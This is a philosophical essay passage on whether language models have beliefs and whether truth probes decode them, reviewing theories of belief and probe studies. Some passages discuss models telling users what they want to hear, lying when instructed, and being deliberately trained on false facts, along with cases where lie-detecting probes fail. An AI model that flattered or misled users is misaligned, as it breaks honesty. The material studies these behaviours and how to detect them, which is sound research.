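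If they are right, no probe could establish belief by itself. The same direction could separate true from false sentences equally well before and after fine-tuning, but be relevant to belief only afterwards. A researcher would also have to know how developers trained the model and what they rewarded.

### Information in the service of goals

Another explanation of why snow has no beliefs is that it isn't trying to do anything. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defined belief and desire together. To desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true. To believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. For example, an agent that wants to meet someone in Paris and books a flight to France acts in a way that will work if Paris is in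 France. On this definition, nothing can have beliefs without desires, so the dictionary has no beliefs, however accurate it is.

Some possible machines would have beliefs on one of these two accounts but not the other. If a model were trained on carefully checked text and its only output were the probability that each sentence is true, it might have beliefs by the standard of Hofweber and colleagues. It would have none by Stalnaker's, because it pursues no goals. A model trained on unchecked text and then given tools and a task could meet Stalnaker's standard but not that of Hofweber and colleagues.

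Stalnaker's account is more useful for a researcher who wants the word "belief" to support predictions about action, because it makes the link to action part of what belief is. It also explains why false beliefs are usually a problem, since people who act on them tend not to get what they want. It has more trouble with beliefs that never affect what anyone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an American who seldom leaves home and believes that there is at least one church in Nice. We can say what he would do if he went looking for a church there, but this seems a roundabout way to describe an opinion he already has.

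### Harding's conditions for a representation

Both accounts take it for granted that there is a state which represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks when a probe has found one. She divides a model into an upstream part, which turns an input s into an activation h(s), and a downstream part, which turns h(s) into an output. A task D is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. The activations for all the inputs in the task, written h(D), represent a property Z if they meet three conditions:

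- **Information:** h(D) bears information about Z.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform D.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to misrepresent Z for some input s in D.

If Z is truth, an accurate probe is evidence only for the information condition. The probe may even compute part of its answer itself. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a network that plays Othello and stores only a record of the moves so far. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn the rules of Othello during training, compute the board from the moves, and output the position of every black tile, although the network never represented the board. The use condition rules out such cases, and testing it requires experiments that alter the activations.

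Harding includes misrepresentation because she wants representations to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one of her examples, a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation can be right only if the model can represent a noun as a verb.

This condition is important for truth probes. Suppose a probe gives a high score to "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The model may be wrong about the capital, or the probe may be misreading the model. On Harding's account, an activation misrepresents an input if it causes the downstream part of the model, working in its usual way, to treat the input as having a property it lacks. So if the model goes on to address letters for the Australian government to Sydney, the model is mistaken. If it writes "Canberra" every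 time, the probe's score is wrong. A probe for beliefs should therefore give the wrong answer wherever the model believes something false. If it had a perfect record on a model that makes mistakes, that would be a reason to doubt that it detects beliefs.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this framework's misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. It also objects to tying each representation to a task, because the resulting claims are less general and so explain less. For belief, at least, we have to keep the possibility of error, since a state that could not be false would not be a belief about Paris. The objection about generality is stronger. A person uses the same belief about Paris to answer a quiz and to plan a holiday, and a finding about one task is not evidence about the other. But Harding's labels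 are a good way to record what researchers have shown so far, and researchers can support a more general claim by testing more tasks.

Harding calls her three conditions building blocks, not a full theory, and she limits them to what components of a system represent, not what the system as a whole takes to be true. A direction could meet all three conditions, and we still might not know whether the model believes anything.

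### Representations and dispositions

According to representationalism, a subject believes P if and only if it has a representation of P that plays a belief-like role in its thinking. The subject must be ready to use the representation to draw relevant conclusions and work out how to get what it wants. Philosophers sometimes say metaphorically that such a representation is in the subject's "belief box".

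A truth direction is most likely to matter under representationalism. A high score along it could be what puts a represented sentence in the "belief box". A score that only labels the sentence would not be enough, because the theory requires the model to use the representation in inference and planning. Jerry Fodor, a leading representationalist, also thought that mental representations have parts that can be rearranged, as words can. Anyone who can believe that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also entertain the thought that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. A single score has no parts, so the structure would have to be elsewhere in the activation.

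Opponents of representationalism reply with the example of Rudolfo, an alien described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He arrives by spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. We know nothing about what is inside his head, but it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. Many people would still say this if we learned that he had no internal representations of the right kind. A representationalist can insist that nothing could behave like Rudolfo without some kind of representation. That is plausible, but the representations needn't be directions. If they needn't be, a failure to find a truth direction in a model would be weak evidence that it had no beliefs.

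Dispositionalists would count Rudolfo as a believer. In the traditional version of their theory, to believe P is to have certain behavioural dispositions related to P. The believer is disposed to say yes when asked whether P, to show surprise if P turns out false, to accept Q when shown that P implies Q, and to rely on P in carrying out plans. A truth direction could help cause these dispositions in a model, much as neurons help cause them in us, but it would not be the belief. A model that had the dispositions without such a direction would still believe P.

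In 1957 Roderick Chisholm pointed out a problem with reducing belief to behaviour. People who share a belief can behave differently, depending on what else they believe and want. Someone who thinks it will rain takes an umbrella only if she thinks the umbrella will keep her dry and she doesn't want to get wet. So we can't say which behaviour goes with a belief without mentioning other beliefs and desires, which the theory was supposed to reduce to behaviour too. This is a practical problem for language models, because whether a model that believes Paris is in France will say so depends on whether it is trying to be accurate, please the user or write a comic story.

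People can hold beliefs they never express. A Muscovite in 1937 might have thought Stalin's purges were wrong and told nobody. More liberal dispositionalists account for such beliefs by including private dispositions, such as a tendency to say something silently to oneself or to feel disapproval. They also give up trying to define belief without mentioning other mental states. On their view, a truth score might be evidence of what a model is disposed to conclude but does not output. It would be evidence of a belief only if the model also had the other dispositions that make up the belief, and it is unclear what in a model should count as a private feeling of surprise.

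### Causal roles

According to functionalism, a state's typical causes and effects, including its relations to other mental states, determine what type of mental state it is. Functionalists often leave the details vague, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal relations that many of them treat as characteristic of belief. Each relation suggests something to look for in a model.

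| In a believer | In a model with a truth direction |
|---|---|
| Reflecting on premises she accepts typically causes belief in what follows from them | After it reads "Anna lives in Paris", the score for "Anna lives in France" rises |
| Attending to something in good conditions typically causes true beliefs about how it looks | After it receives a photograph of a red shirt, "The shirt is red" gets a high score |
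| Believing that an action would bring about something she wants typically causes an intention to do it | Asked to post Anna a card, it addresses the card to France because of the score |
| Believing P typically leads her to assert P when she is being sincere | With no reason to mislead anyone, it says that Anna lives in France because of the score |

The first two rows cover the causes of a belief, and the last two cover its effects. Roughly, a dispositionalist is a functionalist who thinks only the effects define belief. The word "because" matters in the last two rows, since a model might address the card correctly and give the sentence a high score for unrelated reasons. A researcher has to intervene on the score to find out whether it affects how the model addresses the card.

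Of the four theories, this one gives an experimenter the most to test. It also allows for partial success, since a state that met the first and last conditions but did not influence plans would still have part of the role of a belief.

Functionalism's main weakness is its account of what a belief represents. Many philosophers think this depends partly on how evolution or learning produced the state. If so, two states could have the same causes and effects today and represent different things. A functionalist can deny that remote history matters, or can include the causes that operated during learning among a state's typical causes. The second reply suits language models, because developers can in principle examine what a model learned from. It still wouldn't distinguish the two companies' models, which learned from the same files. A functionalist should say that either both models have beliefs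 or neither does, which seems a better verdict than the truth standard's.

### Interpretation and its limits

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) put it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* The view therefore does not require any particular internal state. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by its accuracy, by its power to make predictions in a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently, and by how easily we can derive those predictions. "The apple falls because it wants to reach the ground" is a poor explanation because we have no independent way to specify when the apple wants to. "She wants coffee and thinks the café sells it" is a much better explanation of why someone goes into a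 café. It is less precise than a description of all her atoms, but nobody could use that description to predict whether she will go in.

Lederman and Mahowald think an interpretationist can already make a case for beliefs in language models. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. We can explain these answers far more easily by supposing that the model believes what we told it about Lu, and has some general beliefs about historians of France, than by working from its training data and weights, although that is possible in principle. The explanation still works if the model fabricates a few details, but on this view a model that contradicted itself about everything would have no beliefs.

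On this view, a truth direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. Lederman and Mahowald also expect that better knowledge of a model's internals will not undermine the case that it has beliefs, just as neuroscience has not shown that people lack them. But they say that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, has no beliefs, even if it fools someone for an hour, because explaining it as a lookup table is more accurate and more powerful. This suggests that learning how a system works can undermine the claim that it has beliefs, if it gives us a better explanation that is also manageable. They doubt that this will happen with large models, whose full explanations are enormously complicated, but it could still happen for particular abilities.

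The most serious difficulty is that behaviour may fit several interpretations. If a model always answers "France" when asked where Paris is, we can say either that it believes Paris is in France and wants to tell the truth, or that it believes people expect to hear "France" and wants to please them. Seeing how it answers a user who expects a wrong answer would help us choose between these. Other interpretations are harder to rule out, because we can make any strange belief fit the behaviour by adding a strange desire, such as pairing a belief that Paris is in Japan with a wish to mislead everybody about it. These interpretations usually make predictions harder to derive, which counts against them. But Donald Davidson and Dennett, the best-known interpretationists, both accepted that incompatible interpretations may sometimes do equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which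 one is right.

A truth direction doesn't break the tie by itself, because activations need interpretation too. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that a circuit which outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 may represent the logical "and", or may only be part of an electrical panel. If we swap the labels 0 and 1, the same circuit computes "or". A truth direction is similarly ambiguous. In the two-entry model, the reversed vector (−0.8, −0.6) separates the sentences exactly as well as (0.8, 0.6), but gives the false ones the higher scores. The geometry doesn't determine which end means "true". The experimenter's labels determine which end we call true, and only the way the rest of the network responds to the score could make that end mean "true" for the model.

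### Contact with the world

Some philosophers think all four theories leave out something that a text-trained model lacks. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a system has beliefs in the fullest sense only if it can update them in light of evidence from the world. Grace Helton's work, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, leads to a similar requirement. She holds that believers are obliged to revise a belief when the evidence against it is strong, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't, so a state that its holder can't revise isn't a belief. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so its stored facts seem to fail this test.

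Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models respond to evidence within a conversation, where new text changes the activations. Helton's argument would then allow occurrent beliefs but rule out standing ones. This reply is reasonable, but it describes an unfamiliar kind of believer. If a user proves to a model that a restaurant has closed, the model may accept this but still recommend the restaurant to the next user a minute later.

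Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that words have a definite meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sporting equipment. They say that a language model encodes "bat" as the same vector in either case, so nothing inside it could determine which meaning the word has.

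This is true of the embedding but not of later layers, where attention has brought in information from earlier words. The activation for "bat" after a sentence about cricket will generally differ from the activation after a sentence about caves. Hattangadi and Schoubye have a more general argument that doesn't depend on this point. A community could have a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on the same strings of text would end up with the same weights, so the weights can't determine what the words mean.

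Many philosophers would accept this but deny that it matters. Semantic externalists think that meaning depends partly on causes outside the speaker's head. Hattangadi and Schoubye discuss Mandelkern and Linzen's example of Lucy, who has read only one claim about the mathematician Peano, and it is false. She can still use his name to refer to him, because she got it from people who used it that way. Perhaps models refer to Peano for the same reason. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. If she decided to call her aardvark "Peano", she would be referring to the aardvark.

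Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar case for internal states. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing shapes the model, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model's activations. A state can also represent something that doesn't cause it. A barometer reading, for example, represents a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both. They add that the objection is fragile, since many models now take images as well as text.

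Lederman and Mahowald offer evidence that language models do more than inherit meaning from their training data. They explain how a machine without beliefs could still produce meaningful text. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to him because its author did, and a language model might inherit meaning from its training data in a more complicated way. They then asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a name for them and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, which inherited meaning doesn't explain, because no training text had used the name for him. On a standard theory, a person who introduces a new name must intend it to refer to someone, so Lederman and Mahowald take the case as some evidence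 that models have intentions.

Hattangadi and Schoubye could reply that readers supply the meaning, as they would if an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence. The ant is a poor comparison because its trail is an accident, while the facts about Starlight fit Robespierre one after another. But reliability alone doesn't create linguistic meaning. Lederman and Mahowald themselves imagine a frog that croaks something like "rain" only on nights before it rains, and they deny that the croak is a word. The Starlight case makes it harder to treat a model as a copying machine, but it doesn't show that the model has the intentions a person would have.

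Even if Hattangadi and Schoubye were right about a model's outputs, that alone would not show that its internal states lack content. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a person who sounds out French sentences without knowing any French. Whether the sentences mean anything when she says them is debatable, but she certainly has beliefs.

### Agency

If beliefs and desires come together, as Stalnaker thought, a model needs goals to have beliefs, and its behaviour must be stable enough to explain as the pursuit of those goals. When language models mostly answered single questions, critics could say that they hardly acted at all. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that producing text is already a rich form of action, since a person who could act only by typing might still have beliefs and desires like anyone else's. They cite experiments in which models played bargaining games and adjusted their offers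 after playing the other side.

The premise that models hardly act is out of date as of late 2026. Agents built on language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They break a goal into parts, edit many files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. Some models also control machinery. Goldstein and Levinstein cite PaLM-E, a Google system that joins a language model to a robotic limb. When a user asks for a bag of potato chips, the limb can pick it out from the other objects on the counter. It is natural to say that a coding agent edited a file because it believed the bug was there, and this explanation helps us predict what the agent will do if the test still fails.

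Goldstein and Levinstein have three reservations about such agents. Users supply the goals, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may come from competing influences, such as its training and its instructions, rather than a unified set of desires. The first reservation seems weak, because employees also take many of their goals from other people, and Stalnaker's definition doesn't depend on where a desire came from. The second limits how long a belief can last, but an agent could still hold one for an afternoon's work. Some products also save notes for later sessions, though the model has to read them again.

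The third reservation is that there may be no believer with stable aims. Small changes in wording can produce very different behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs to models. They suggest that each session might involve a separate agent, so that an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. They also suggest that one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied answers, some of which would then be lies. A probe's scores can reasonably vary between sessions if each session has its own agent, but they should stay the same while the answers change if one agent is telling different users what they want to hear.

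An agent's success on long projects supports the claim that it has something like beliefs more directly than it supports any claim about truth directions. An agent that finds and fixes a bug must keep track of where the bug is, but it may do so without computing a general score for truth, for instance by re-reading its own notes.

### Consciousness and moral status

Many people's first objection to machine belief is that machines don't feel anything, and some theories of belief support this objection. One recent dispositionalist account holds that to believe something is to feel conviction about it or be disposed to feel it, so a system without feelings would have no beliefs. Most of the theories above don't require feelings. Lederman and Mahowald note that rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs on a wide range of philosophical views, and they don't claim that language models are conscious.

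*Deflating Deflationism* argues for a sharp distinction between belief and consciousness. Belief may require only an internal state with the right content and causal powers. Consciousness is subjective experience, which many theorists think requires a highly integrated system, perhaps with emotions and self-awareness. A model's reports of feelings are weak evidence that it has them, because its training on people's descriptions of their feelings is a competing explanation for the reports. Its training to predict text doesn't compete in the same way with the claim that it has beliefs about Paris, because acquiring those beliefs could be part of how it learned to predict text.

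This undemanding kind of belief may be too minimal to count as belief. *Deflating Deflationism* calls it "F-belief", after Fodor, and allows that human belief may involve more. People feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against what they believe, and some psychologists and philosophers think this discomfort is part of what belief is. A definition that included every such feature would apply only to humans, while one that included almost none would apply to chess computers. The paper argues that F-belief is a real and basic mental kind, not an arbitrary stipulation. But a model has F-beliefs only if its internal states have the required causal powers. A truth direction whose scores affected nothing would not qualify, so even the least demanding of these theories requires more than a probe can show.

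We could learn little about whether a model matters morally just from knowing that it has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein connect the two through desire. They cite an important account on which being harmed means having one's desires frustrated, and they add that consciousness may be required too. If belief requires desire, as on Stalnaker's definition, then a model with beliefs would meet part of the condition for being capable of being harmed. If belief requires only the right sort of representation, a model could have many beliefs but no desires, and on the desire account it could not be harmed. Proving that models have no beliefs would not settle whether they matter morally either, since a creature might be able to feel pain without believing anything.

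## Whether a probe finds truth or something that goes with it

A probe can't establish everything these theories require of a belief, but a researcher who relies on a probe still has to show that it decodes truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition by degrees. Accuracy requires the decoded states to be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs.

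If the decoded states are credences, we need a way to score them. The Brier score penalises a credence x by (1 − x)² if the sentence is true and by x² if it is false, so an output of 0.90 for "Paris is in France" gets a penalty of 0.01 and an output of 0.25 for "Paris is in Japan" gets about 0.06. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for a strictly proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is one because someone whose real credence is p expects a penalty of p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² for reporting x, which is smallest when x = p. They also suggest testing claims whose truth the model has no way to determine, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars, where a confident answer either way would be a bad sign.

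### Why beliefs should mostly be true

One reason to credit language models with beliefs is that doing so would help explain their success. A model may plan a good rail journey to Paris because it correctly represents Paris as being in France. If its decoded states were mostly false but it still planned good journeys, something else would have to explain its success. Herrmann and Levinstein think there would then be little point in calling those states beliefs.

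They also appeal to the principle of charity, which Donald Davidson and David Lewis used to explain how we could work out what a stranger believes. Suppose a stranger says a certain word whenever it starts to rain. We take the word to mean "rain" because we assume that he has noticed the weather. If we allowed that he might be wrong about everything, we could translate his words in any way we liked. Davidson therefore held that an interpreter has to begin by treating the stranger as a "believer of truths".

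We can also use charity to decide which end of the truth direction means "true" in the two-entry model. If a high score on (0.8, 0.6) means "true", the model is right about Paris. If a high score on the reversed vector means "true", the model is wrong about nearly everything, so the first reading is more charitable. But this reasoning assumes that the model has beliefs and only helps us decide which ones it has.

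The accuracy condition applies only to questions that the model's training should have equipped it to answer, just as we don't need to assume that the stranger is right about monetary policy. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may never have encountered Bissau, the capital of Guinea-Bissau. If so, labelling a sentence about Bissau "true" records what the experimenter knows, and a probe that misclassifies the sentence may still be reading the model correctly.

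We also have to know the answers ourselves. This rules out questions such as whether humans have free will or whether most people benefit from multivitamins, although we would most like to know what a model thinks about questions like these.

### Azaria and Mitchell's probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, expected language models to keep track of whether statements are true because doing so helps them predict text. A writer who has just written "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to explain next that this is an old misconception, whereas one who has written "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets.

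The dataset contains 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Most came from tables. For example, the row for hydrogen supplied the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapping in a value from another row produced the false claim that the number is 34. ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people then checked them.

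Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a small neural network, so it could pick up more complicated patterns than a single direction. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning which cities belong to which countries. About half the sentences were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. At the best layer, the probe's accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7b, two models from Meta. With Llama 2, it ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. When they instead showed OPT a few solved examples and asked it whether each sentence was true, OPT was right only about 54% of the time.

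The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT generated. Its accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and raising the score a sentence needed to count as true improved this to 71% at best. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that such sentences are less clearly true or false. Their judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, for example, although it is true in winter. But OPT may also have believed some of the falsehoods it generated, and an accurate probe of its beliefs would then have classified them as true.

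### Sentences with "not" in them

Levinstein and Herrmann, who proposed the accuracy condition, had earlier tested this method on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they trained probes on other topics and found that they classified 81–83% of the scientific facts correctly. They then negated the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes classified only 37–41% of these sentences correctly, which is worse than guessing. When the original scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies were added to the training data, new probes still reached only 53–60% on the negated facts.

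A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify each negated sentence the same way as the original. If it was right about 82% of the originals, it would be right about only 18% of the negations. The actual figure was closer to 40%, so the probes must have responded to negation to some extent, but they weren't detecting truth. They may have been detecting something like whether "the earth" and "orbits the sun" go together, which matched truth in the original datasets because few of those sentences contained a negation.

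Some readers thought that Levinstein and Herrmann had probed the wrong layers, since they used three of the last nine layers of a 60-layer model. A commenter on *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a short version of their paper posted online, had found that layer 22 of 80 worked best in a newer Llama model. Azaria and Mitchell's probes for Llama 2 also did best in the middle of the network. Probes on an earlier layer might well have done better on negations. But the late-layer probes had done well on ordinary sentences, so high accuracy on those sentences was not enough to show that a probe was detecting truth.

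These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and researchers now include negated sentences when they fit a probe. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a truth direction in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, that perfectly separates true from false among affirmative statements and among negated ones.

### Later probes on unfamiliar sentences

Recent studies often report a probe's AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false sentence scores higher than every true one. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a wrong offset doesn't affect it.

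Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered sentences by adding typos, negating them, translating them into French or Spanish, or rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. On Azaria and Mitchell's original sentences, their probes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as the altered sentences became less like ordinary text. The drop can't be due only to a lack of altered sentences in the training data, since Haller and colleagues trained probes on those too. When they prompted the model to judge whether each sentence was true, its answers deteriorated even faster. The model itself may therefore have become less able to distinguish true sentences from false ones, in which case a probe for its beliefs should also do worse.

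Other studies have used ordinary sentences but varied the kind of truth involved. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four, but the fiction set raises a question about what the probes detect. It counts "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although Frodo never existed. The sentence is literally true if we understand it as a claim about what happens in the book. But the probes might also be detecting whether an informed person would say the sentence.

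The same probes did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. They did no better when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that false statements were expected. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the information was present in the activations. But we would need labelled examples of each difficult case to find it, and we can't supply them for cases we haven't thought of.

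In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues tried to remove misleading cues from the training data. They had three models of 2 or 3 billion parameters answer trivia questions, then added "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to detect whether the added word was correct. They paired right and wrong answers equally often with each word, so a cue such as answer length could not predict the label on its own.

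On two sets of questions that the probes had never seen, their AUC was 0.68–0.74 and 0.57–0.68. They did better than conventional probes in five of six comparisons, but the scores are still modest. Even with the balancing, if right answers tend to be short, a non-linear probe can learn that "True" is usually correct after a short answer and "False" after a long one. This shortcut would help on new questions only if right answers tended to be short there too.

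### The argument from coinciding properties

Better training data can remove particular misleading cues, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a more general problem would remain even if a probe did very well.

1. To measure a probe's accuracy, we need sentences that we can confidently label as true or false.
2. We can confidently label only settled claims.
3. Settled claims that are true are usually also widely believed and easy to verify online, and those that are false are usually neither.
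4. A probe that read any one of these properties would therefore get almost the same score.
5. So a high score doesn't tell us which property the probe reads.

They compare this to a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier may learn to recognise grass, and then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. They list eleven properties that a truth probe might detect instead of truth, including "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "true or asserted in textbooks".

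Mistaken labels make the problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset of scientific facts includes the claim that humans have five senses. Textbooks say this, but it isn't clearly true. If the dataset labels it as true, a probe that tracks what textbooks say may do better on this sentence than one that tracks truth.

We can try to separate the properties by choosing unusual sentences. Suppose an experimenter called Anna rolls a four this morning and mentions it only in the prompt she gives the model.

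| Sentence | True? | Widely believed? | Easily verified online? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | No |
| Oranjestad is a city in Aruba | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon | No | Yes | No |
| Anna rolled a four this morning | Yes | No | No |

A probe for any of the three properties gets the sentences about Paris right. On all five sentences, a probe for truth gets five right, a probe for what people can easily verify online gets four, and a probe for what people widely believe gets two. These differences shrink in a large dataset with few unusual sentences. If only one sentence in fifty were like the last three, a probe for widely held belief would still be 98% accurate.

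The sentence about Oranjestad comes from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, which also includes the atomic number of scandium. Most people have never heard of Oranjestad, and most have no opinion about scandium's atomic number, so widespread belief, taken literally, is a poor explanation of Azaria and Mitchell's results. "Believed by most people who have looked into it" is a better explanation, and none of the sentences in the table clearly rules it out. The prompt states Anna's sentence, so a probe could give it a high score for that reason alone. She would need further sentences to rule this out.

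*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly concludes from its experiments that finding out what a probe measures requires test cases that separate the candidate properties. The fullest tests of this kind are in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026). They built three datasets. True answers were less likely than false ones in the first, contradicted what a character in the prompt believed in the second, and disobeyed an instruction in the third. In one example from the third dataset, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

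They tested a probe trained on plain statements about cities and translations, including negated ones, in the style of Marks and Tegmark. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its AUC was 0.98 when truth differed from likelihood, which is good evidence that it wasn't just measuring how probable a sentence was under the model. Its AUC fell to 0.62 when truth differed from the character's belief. When truth differed from obedience, its AUC was 0.07, so it nearly always gave higher scores to wrong answers in the right format. It seems to have been tracking something closer to whether an answer was a proper response, which is easy to mistake for truth when nobody has given an instruction. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.4 on the obedience test. The exception scored 0.96, but it ranked answers completely backwards when truth differed from the character's belief.

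Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe. They added questions that the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, so that truth no longer went with obedience or likelihood in the training data. The new probe scored 1.00 on all three tests, which they say is unsurprising because they designed its training data to separate these properties. A more informative result is that the probe also scored 0.98 at telling true answers from false ones when both followed a prompt asking the model to play someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther.

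But they expect to find more properties that probes confuse with truth. In another model, Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.17 on the role-playing test. The new probe's success on the arithmetic example also doesn't rule out that it tracks widespread belief instead of truth, because almost everyone believes the true statement that 7 and 6 make 13 and can easily check it.

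The historical statements in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* come closer to separating truth from popularity. For each of 15 historical figures or types of person, the study compared falsehoods that people of the time would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, with falsehoods on similar topics that they would have rejected. Before the model took on a role, the two groups had nearly the same average score on a truth probe. If the probe had been measuring whether many people had ever believed a claim, the first group should have scored higher.

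The study also found a direction that separated the two groups of falsehoods, and it was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so this adds only limited evidence. Hardly anyone believes in the aether today, so a probe that tracked what people believe now would also have given both groups low scores. A better test would use misconceptions that are still common, like the one about the Great Wall, and a probe trained without any of them.

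Some alternatives to truth are more plausible than others. A probe can only read a property that activations carry information about. Information about what people tend to say is obviously useful for predicting text, while information about how easily someone could verify a claim online is less useful. We can therefore concentrate on separating truth from what people commonly say, rather than giving equal weight to every property on Levinstein and Herrmann's list.

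It is especially hard to rule out that a probe detects what people accept rather than what is true. We label scientific claims by what scientists accept, so we can't yet correctly label a sentence on which all scientists are wrong. We could wait until they discover their mistake and then test a model trained before the discovery. But that model would have had little opportunity to know the truth, so the accuracy condition wouldn't apply to the sentence. Arithmetic offers a partial solution, because a model may be able to work out a long multiplication that nobody has done before, and we can check the answer with a calculator. Even then, the probe could be detecting what people would accept if they did the calculation.

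Whether a probe reads truth or expert opinion matters for belief, because representing that people accept a claim is different from accepting it oneself. Someone can know that most people think the Great Wall is visible from the Moon without thinking so herself. The difference also matters if we want to use the probe on unsettled questions, where expert opinion and truth may differ and we have no labels to check the probe against. For many other purposes, it would not matter much.

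### The systematically deceived model

A probe that reads beliefs correctly will give wrong answers wherever the beliefs are false, as Harding's misrepresentation condition implies. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The scores helped to predict whether a model would take an answer back. This suggests that the probes may read the model's own judgement, which can differ from the truth. A probe that worked badly might be just as inaccurate, but we would not expect its scores to help predict retractions.

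A few errors of this kind don't violate the accuracy condition, which only requires most of the decoded states to be right. But a developer could train a model on text that puts every city in the wrong country. If the model is trained on thousands of statements that Paris is in Japan, and plans journeys accordingly, it seems natural to say that it believes this. Yet its beliefs about where cities are, even if we decoded them correctly, would nearly all be false and would fail the accuracy condition.

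If we trained a probe on this model with correct labels, we might even get its beliefs backwards. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his views. Similarly, if the model has learned to accept every false sentence in our dataset and reject every true one, the most accurate probe will give high scores to the sentences the model rejects. Applying charity here leads to the same mistake, because we would choose the end of the direction that makes the model right.

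Herrmann and Levinstein recognise this difficulty and compare a developer who controls everything a model reads to Descartes's demon, who deceives his victim about everything. One solution would be to require beliefs to be reasonable given the model's training data and prompts, instead of true. The deceived model would then pass, because its evidence supports "Paris is in Japan". Lewis's version of charity is close to this proposal, since he thought we should ascribe to someone the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training.

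Herrmann and Levinstein call this position tenable but reject it for practical reasons. We can look up whether Paris is in Japan, but it is much harder to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. They also argue that reasonable beliefs don't explain success as well as true ones do. People who rely on a model's reasonable but false beliefs about train times will still miss their trains. They allow that a reasonableness standard might be better for models trained on specially selected or synthetic text.

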